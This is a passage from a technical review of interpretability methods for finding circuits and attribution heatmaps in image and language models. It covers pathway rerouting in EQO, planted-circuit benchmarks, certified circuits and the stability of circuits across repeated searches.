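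Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the years circuit, and about 20% from the other circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. A circuit can therefore be far better than chance and still be incomplete and contain unnecessary edges.

Randomising a network's weights tests the attribution method rather than a particular circuit. For heatmaps, researchers replace the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and the heatmap should gradually lose its structure. If it still outlines a zebra when the network no longer recognises anything, the method was probably tracing edges in the photograph.

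Repeating the search on a network with random weights would also be a useful check for circuits. Such a network still gives slightly different outputs for a zebra and for the inpainted background, so the search can still return a circuit. If that circuit were as small and as faithful as the one from the trained network, the original result would be little evidence about what the network learned. If it were larger or less faithful, that would show only that the result depends on the learned weights. The original circuit could still use learned features that the intact network did not rely on.

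### Pathway rerouting

If insertion measures how good a heatmap is, optimising it directly seems sensible. Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce heatmaps with high insertion scores. They call this approach principled, provided that insertion curves measure something desirable, and report that it passes the weight-randomisation check.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025, revised 2026) shows what can go wrong. Its method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), learns five nested masks for each photograph, which keep between 10% and 90% of it. EQO adjusts the masks by gradient steps to raise the logit of the predicted class, then averages them to produce the heatmap.

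EQO had the highest insertion scores of any method in the study. On ImageNet it reached 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But its heatmaps were scattered fragments, and its deletion scores were worse than Grad-CAM's. The patterns in its masks produced the right answer through features other than the ones the network used on the original photograph, an effect Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

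They measure it with a probe called ρ:

1. Run the network on the original photograph. In its last block of features, set to zero the channel whose removal lowers the class probability most. Repeat until the probability has fallen to half of its original value or less.
2. Keep those channels at zero and measure the heatmap's insertion score again.
3. Divide the new score by the original one.

If removing the channels lowers an insertion score from 0.50 to 0.20, ρ is 0.4, so 40% of the score remains. If it lowers a score from 0.80 to 0.64, ρ is 0.8. Removing these channels cuts the full photograph's class probability by at least half, so a heatmap that relies on the same features should lose a similar share of its score.

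On 3,000 photographs, ρ averaged 0.793 for EQO with VGG16 and 0.822 with ResNet50. For the other methods with reasonably high insertion scores, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.46. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 left ρ at about 0.995 for every method, so the drop doesn't come from just setting some channels to zero.

A high ρ could also mean that EQO activates the original features so strongly that losing some of them barely changes the probability. A second test makes rerouting more convincing. Zhang and McMillan applied EQO to an entirely black image, targeting each of the other ImageNet classes. The final prediction was the target class in 93–100% of cases in five convolutional networks, and in 99.5% in the vision transformer DeiT-Small. A black image contains no evidence for any of these classes, but the replacement colour was not black, so the masks could create patterns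 by blending the two colours.

To prevent this, Zhang and McMillan filter the gradients that adjust the masks. Their filter, ClipGrad, compares each hidden activation with its value on the original photograph and discards any gradient that would push it further away. If the original value is 2 and the current one is 3, the filter blocks a push towards 4 but allows one back towards 2. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original photograph. These are the results for VGG16:

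| Method | Insertion score | Deletion score | ρ | Requested class from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | not tested |
| EQO without a filter | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| EQO with the looser version | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.1% |

Both filters lose much of the insertion score, which suggests that much of EQO's advantage came from rerouting. A third version shows why one probe is not enough. It blocks pushes away from the original value in only one direction, and its ρ was a normal 0.424, but it still produced the requested class from a black image in 95.2% of cases.

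The evidence from ρ is weaker for vision transformers. A version that removes image patches instead of channels gave 0.453 for unfiltered EQO in DeiT-Small, slightly below the scores of two established heatmap methods. The case for rerouting in these models depends on the black images and on how far the activations moved from their original values. The probe also relies on setting channels to zero. Using means instead sometimes gave ratios above 1, and Zhang and McMillan did not try activation patching.

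The same problem can affect circuits, because keeping only some edges resembles keeping only some pixels. In the network with stripes and shape, B alone restores the full logit of 5, although the intact network sent nothing through it. Methods that learn which edges to keep, such as EQO, seem most vulnerable because they adjust many numbers at once until the output is right. Żukowska and colleagues recommend testing a circuit with a different measure from the one used to find it, and they prune by logit but test by accuracy. This guards against fitting one measure, but both measures depend only on the output, so a circuit that uses a different route from the intact network could still pass.

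A more direct check is to compare the activations inside the running circuit with those in the intact network. B would be 5 in one and 0 in the other. The causality score of the residual replacement model also applies to the inside of the circuit, but it tests whether features depend on one another, not whether they keep their original values. Zhang and McMillan studied heatmaps, so it is still unclear how often circuit discovery produces rerouted circuits.

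### Planted circuits

The best way to test a method is on a network whose circuit is already known. Shi and colleagues used two small transformers whose weights were compiled from a program, so the program determines the circuit. Both circuits passed all three strict tests, while none of the four circuits that people had found in trained language models passed all three. This supports the tests, although a compiled network is probably much tidier than a trained one.

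Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, includes a language model trained to contain a known circuit for choosing who receives an object. The score is the AUC for telling the circuit's edges apart from the others. Arad and colleagues report these scores alongside the CMD of the same methods on GPT-2 small, where the true circuit is unknown:

| Method | AUC on the planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
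|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, corrupted activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All four methods are well above chance at finding the planted edges, but none is close to perfect. The methods also rank differently in the two columns. EAP with mean activations is second best at finding the planted circuit but by far the worst at reproducing GPT-2's behaviour. This may be partly because the CMD test uses corrupted activations, which favours methods that used them in the search. The two columns also come from different models, and one planted circuit is too few to settle which method is best.

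Results on one model may not carry over to another. A newer method in the same comparison scores whole paths instead of edges. On the task about who receives an object, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, not far from the 0.72 for random scores.

MIB and the compiled transformers are limited to language models, and there appears to be no equivalent benchmark for image models. The closest substitutes are the small car circuit found by hand in InceptionV1 and a network that Rajaram and colleagues retrained on pictures of two objects. In the retrained network, they knew the concepts in advance but not which channels or edges were involved. Testing on a vision transformer with a planted circuit would show whether Vi-CD's circuits, which are much smaller than EAP-IG's, are also closer to the true circuit.

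## Whether the same circuit is found again

When nobody knows the true circuit, a researcher can at least repeat the search and see whether it gives the same answer. A faithful circuit may still depend on the images used to find it. Suppose a method averages each channel's score over three zebra photographs and keeps the two highest channels:

| Channel | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Average of all three | Average without photo 3 |
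|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ears | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grass | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

The circuit consists of the stripes and ears channels when all three photographs are used, and the stripes and grass channels when the third is left out. Of the three channels that appear in either circuit, only stripes is in both, so the overlap (Jaccard similarity) is 1/3.

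The threshold matters too. If a stricter threshold gives 100 edges and a looser one gives the same 100 plus 150 more, the overlap is only 0.4, although the ranking is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that moving from one tested threshold to the next changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. The random seed matters whenever a method samples its images or starts from random values.

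Other settings can have an even larger effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied how EAP-IG combines scores across prompts and how it replaces activations. For a Llama language model completing a range of years, one such change reduced the circuit's overlap with the study's median circuit to 0.086.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, look for the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the images. Their procedure works with any discovery method that either selects or rejects each unit or edge:

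1. Delete each image from the dataset with probability p_del, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining images and record which units it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times to estimate p_u, the probability that the method selects unit u.
4. Include u if p_u > τ, exclude it if 1 − p_u > τ, and abstain otherwise. Units on which the procedure abstains stay out of the circuit.

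In the zebra example with p_del = ½, the seven possible sets of one or more photographs are equally likely. The method selects stripes for all seven sets, ears for four and grass for three. With τ = 0.95, the procedure includes stripes and abstains on ears and grass.

An edit adds, removes or replaces one image. Suppose r edits turn one dataset into another. In any run that deletes all the edited images, both datasets leave the same photographs, so the discovery method gives the same result. This happens with probability at least p_del^r, so the edits can change p_u by at most 1 − p_del^r. If p_u starts above τ, it therefore stays above ½ as long as

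τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ ½

The largest whole number of edits that satisfies this is

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del ⌋

For images, Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6. These values give a ratio of 1.17, which rounds down to r = 1, so the guarantee covers one edit to a set of 50 photographs.

Let Ã_u(D) be the decision for unit u on dataset D. The theorem states that if the procedure includes or excludes u, then, with 99.9% confidence,

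Ã_u(D′) = Ã_u(D) for every dataset D′ within r edits of D

The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that most runs will still select each included unit, because it shows only that p_u stays above ½, not above τ. One edit could lower p_u from 0.96 to 0.56 and make the procedure abstain on a unit it had included. An edit could also make the procedure include a unit on which it had abstained.

The repeated runs take little compute for methods that score each image separately, because the procedure can store and reuse those scores. On one GPU, finding a certified circuit for one class took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for an ordinary circuit.

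### Accuracy, size and unfamiliar images

Anani and colleagues tested ResNet-101, a convolutional classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes. The nodes were the 3,840 channels at the ends of its four main stages, and the discovery method kept the most relevant channels in each. To test a circuit, they set all other channels to zero and measured accuracy on photographs of the target class. The table gives the highest accuracy across circuit sizes and the share of channels kept at that size:

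| Test photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate in every row, although the first row reuses the photographs from the search. When Anani and colleagues included every channel selected in more than half of the 1,000 runs, accuracy improved less, so the strict threshold matters as well as the averaging.

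But these accuracies are a poor measure of whether the circuit explains the network. The full network recognises only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so a faithful circuit should fail on most of them too, rather than reach 94%. As in the comparison of Vi-CD with EAP-IG, the test uses only photographs of the target class, so it would not reveal a bias towards that class. Removing the channels that support other classes could cause such a bias.

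The gains also depend on the architecture. On ViT-B/16, certified circuits were at most about 2 points more accurate than ordinary ones. On GPT-2 small, where the procedure selected edges using EAP-IG, both kinds of circuit reached 100% accuracy on three text tasks, but the certified ones had 38–75% fewer edges.

Some of the GPT-2 certificates cover 42 or more edits to a set of 100 prompts. To cover that many, the procedure deletes 99% of the prompts in each run, leaving one on average. For images, circuits certified against 59 edits were good with 1,000 photographs per class but not with 50.

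Anani and colleagues also repeated the search on the unfamiliar photographs. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet counterparts than ordinary circuits did. Across 40 random seeds, the certified circuits' average overlap was 0.973, but those runs all used the same photographs and differed only in which ones they deleted.

### Stability is not truth

The certificate shows that the method's output is stable, not that the selected units produced the network's answer. A method that always selected the first 100 channels, whatever the images, would be certified for any number of edits. A circuit that reroutes the computation could also be stable.

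Anani and colleagues argue that abstaining removes misleading cues. In their circuit for digital watches, the included channels respond to watch faces, while many of the channels the procedure abstained on respond to hands and wrists. Abstaining can only remove cues that vary between photographs. If every picture of a crocodile contained water, a channel that responds to water could be as stable as one that responds to teeth.

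Removing such cues may not be desirable. If the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit meant to explain its predictions should include that cue, even though a circuit without it may detect watches better.

### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether low overlap between two circuits means that they are different mechanisms, using five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sequence of words, then ten unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and the model had to copy the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control condition, and kept the copying rule the same throughout.

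They ran ACDC three times for each condition with fresh words. To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the edges common to all five conditions and added further edges that the search had selected for one band. The last column divides the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on that band:

| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain that transfers |
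|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Changing the band lowered the overlap by only 0.01 to 0.03, much less than the variation between repeated runs on the same band. The extra edges helped nearly as much on the other bands as on their own. In the largest model, they raised accuracy from about 12% to 88% on their own band and to 85% on the others.

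Activations were also interchangeable between bands. In all but the smallest model, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. Each model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

These tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules. The model either copied a word or recalled a memorised pair, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other.

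The level of detail also affects the comparison. If a test keeps every outgoing edge of the selected units, two circuits with the same units but different edges become identical.

The conclusion that there is one mechanism applies at the level of heads, MLP blocks and their connections. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all word positions at once, so the same edge could still carry different features or act at different positions. A second task, subject–verb agreement, gave similar transfer results, but neither task involved images.

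*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports another case in which different edges had similar effects. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, circuits from two samples of examples had an edge overlap of 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another. The steering vectors built from these circuits were much more alike, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. This is partly because the method averages over features, so a few different edges barely change the result.

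### Better scores and reworded prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to how EAP-IG scores edges. Their method, CEAP, replaces the average gradient with conductance, which pairs each small change in an activation with the gradient at that step.

Suppose an activation rises by 2 in the first half of the steps and then stays constant, while its gradient is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gives 2 × ½ = 1, but conductance gives 0, because the activation changes only when the gradient is 0. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of the variation in circuits between samples therefore came from the scoring method.

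Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Low overlap alone cannot establish this, since the different circuits found by Bayat Makou and colleagues transferred well. However, Wu and colleagues give one example of a functional difference, in which patching a circuit found on one sentence pushed the model towards the wrong verb form on another.

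A class of photographs may resemble a set of templates, since a zebra can appear close up, in a herd or partly hidden. Averaging scores over all the photographs in a class could merge several routes into one circuit. Comparing the circuits found separately for each kind of photograph would show whether this happens.

### Spectral analysis of gradients

*Beyond Patching* tries to find circuits that depend less on wording by using what the gradients of many paraphrases have in common. The method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, needs no corrupted inputs for the search:

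1. Take 100 prompts for a task, with five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases of each prompt.
2. Group the weights in each layer into an attention block and an MLP block. For each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared length.
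3. Multiply the block's consistency by each unit's share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights. The result is the unit's score.

To measure consistency, the method scales each prompt's gradient to length 1, averages the scaled gradients and takes the length of the average. If two scaled gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.8, 0.4) and the consistency is 0.89. Two opposite gradients would have a consistency of 0.

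The researchers tested the method on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For the task about who receives an object, researchers had already identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The method's ten highest-ranked heads were all among these 26, and so were EAP-IG's top ten. Over the whole ranking, the method's average precision was 0.69, compared with 0.86–0.89 for EAP and its variants and about 0.18 for chance. On three other tasks in GPT-2 small, the method needed roughly 20–40 heads to match the effect EAP-IG achieved with 5–15.

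Average precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 as the number of paraphrases varied from 2 to 15, with three random seeds for each setting. With five paraphrases, the chosen setting, an average of 9.3 of the top ten heads were correct. This suggests that the quality of the ranking is stable, but two equally good rankings can still contain different heads. The method ranks units rather than edges, so it doesn't trace a route between them. Images would need a visual equivalent of paraphrases, perhaps different crops or backgrounds.

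### Redundancy or noise

Suppose two searches find circuits that both reproduce a behaviour. Edges A, B and C are in both, but one circuit also has X and the other has Y, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. X and Y might be substitutes, so that the network needs only one of them. Or neither might matter, and noise in the scores led each search to keep a useless edge. These experiments would distinguish the two cases:

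| Experiment | If X and Y are substitutes | If X and Y are noise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only A, B and C | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour remains |
| Remove X from the full network | Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains |
| Remove Y from the full network | Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains |
| Remove both from the full network | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour remains |

Testing each circuit on the other's data would not distinguish noise from redundancy, because both circuits work in either case. Using more images is only a partial test, because although it should reduce noise, it could also make the search choose the same one of two substitutes every time. The overlap would then be higher even though the redundancy was still there.

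Evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues suggests that only some of the edges that vary across conditions are noise. Keeping only the edges common to all five conditions left the largest model with about 12% accuracy, so the other edges can't all be noise. But keeping the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest, so most of the rarer edges were unnecessary once those were present.

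Removing a whole circuit lowered accuracy to below 0.5% in every case, which rules out a second complete route that uses none of the circuit's edges. Some edges could still substitute for others within a common route. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that establishing redundancy in the model itself would require targeted removal of several circuits.

Żukowska and colleagues suggest that redundancy explains the variation between Vi-CD's runs, and the same experiments could test this. Testing each pair of circuits would take only a few forward passes per batch of photographs, compared with about 2,000 for each search.
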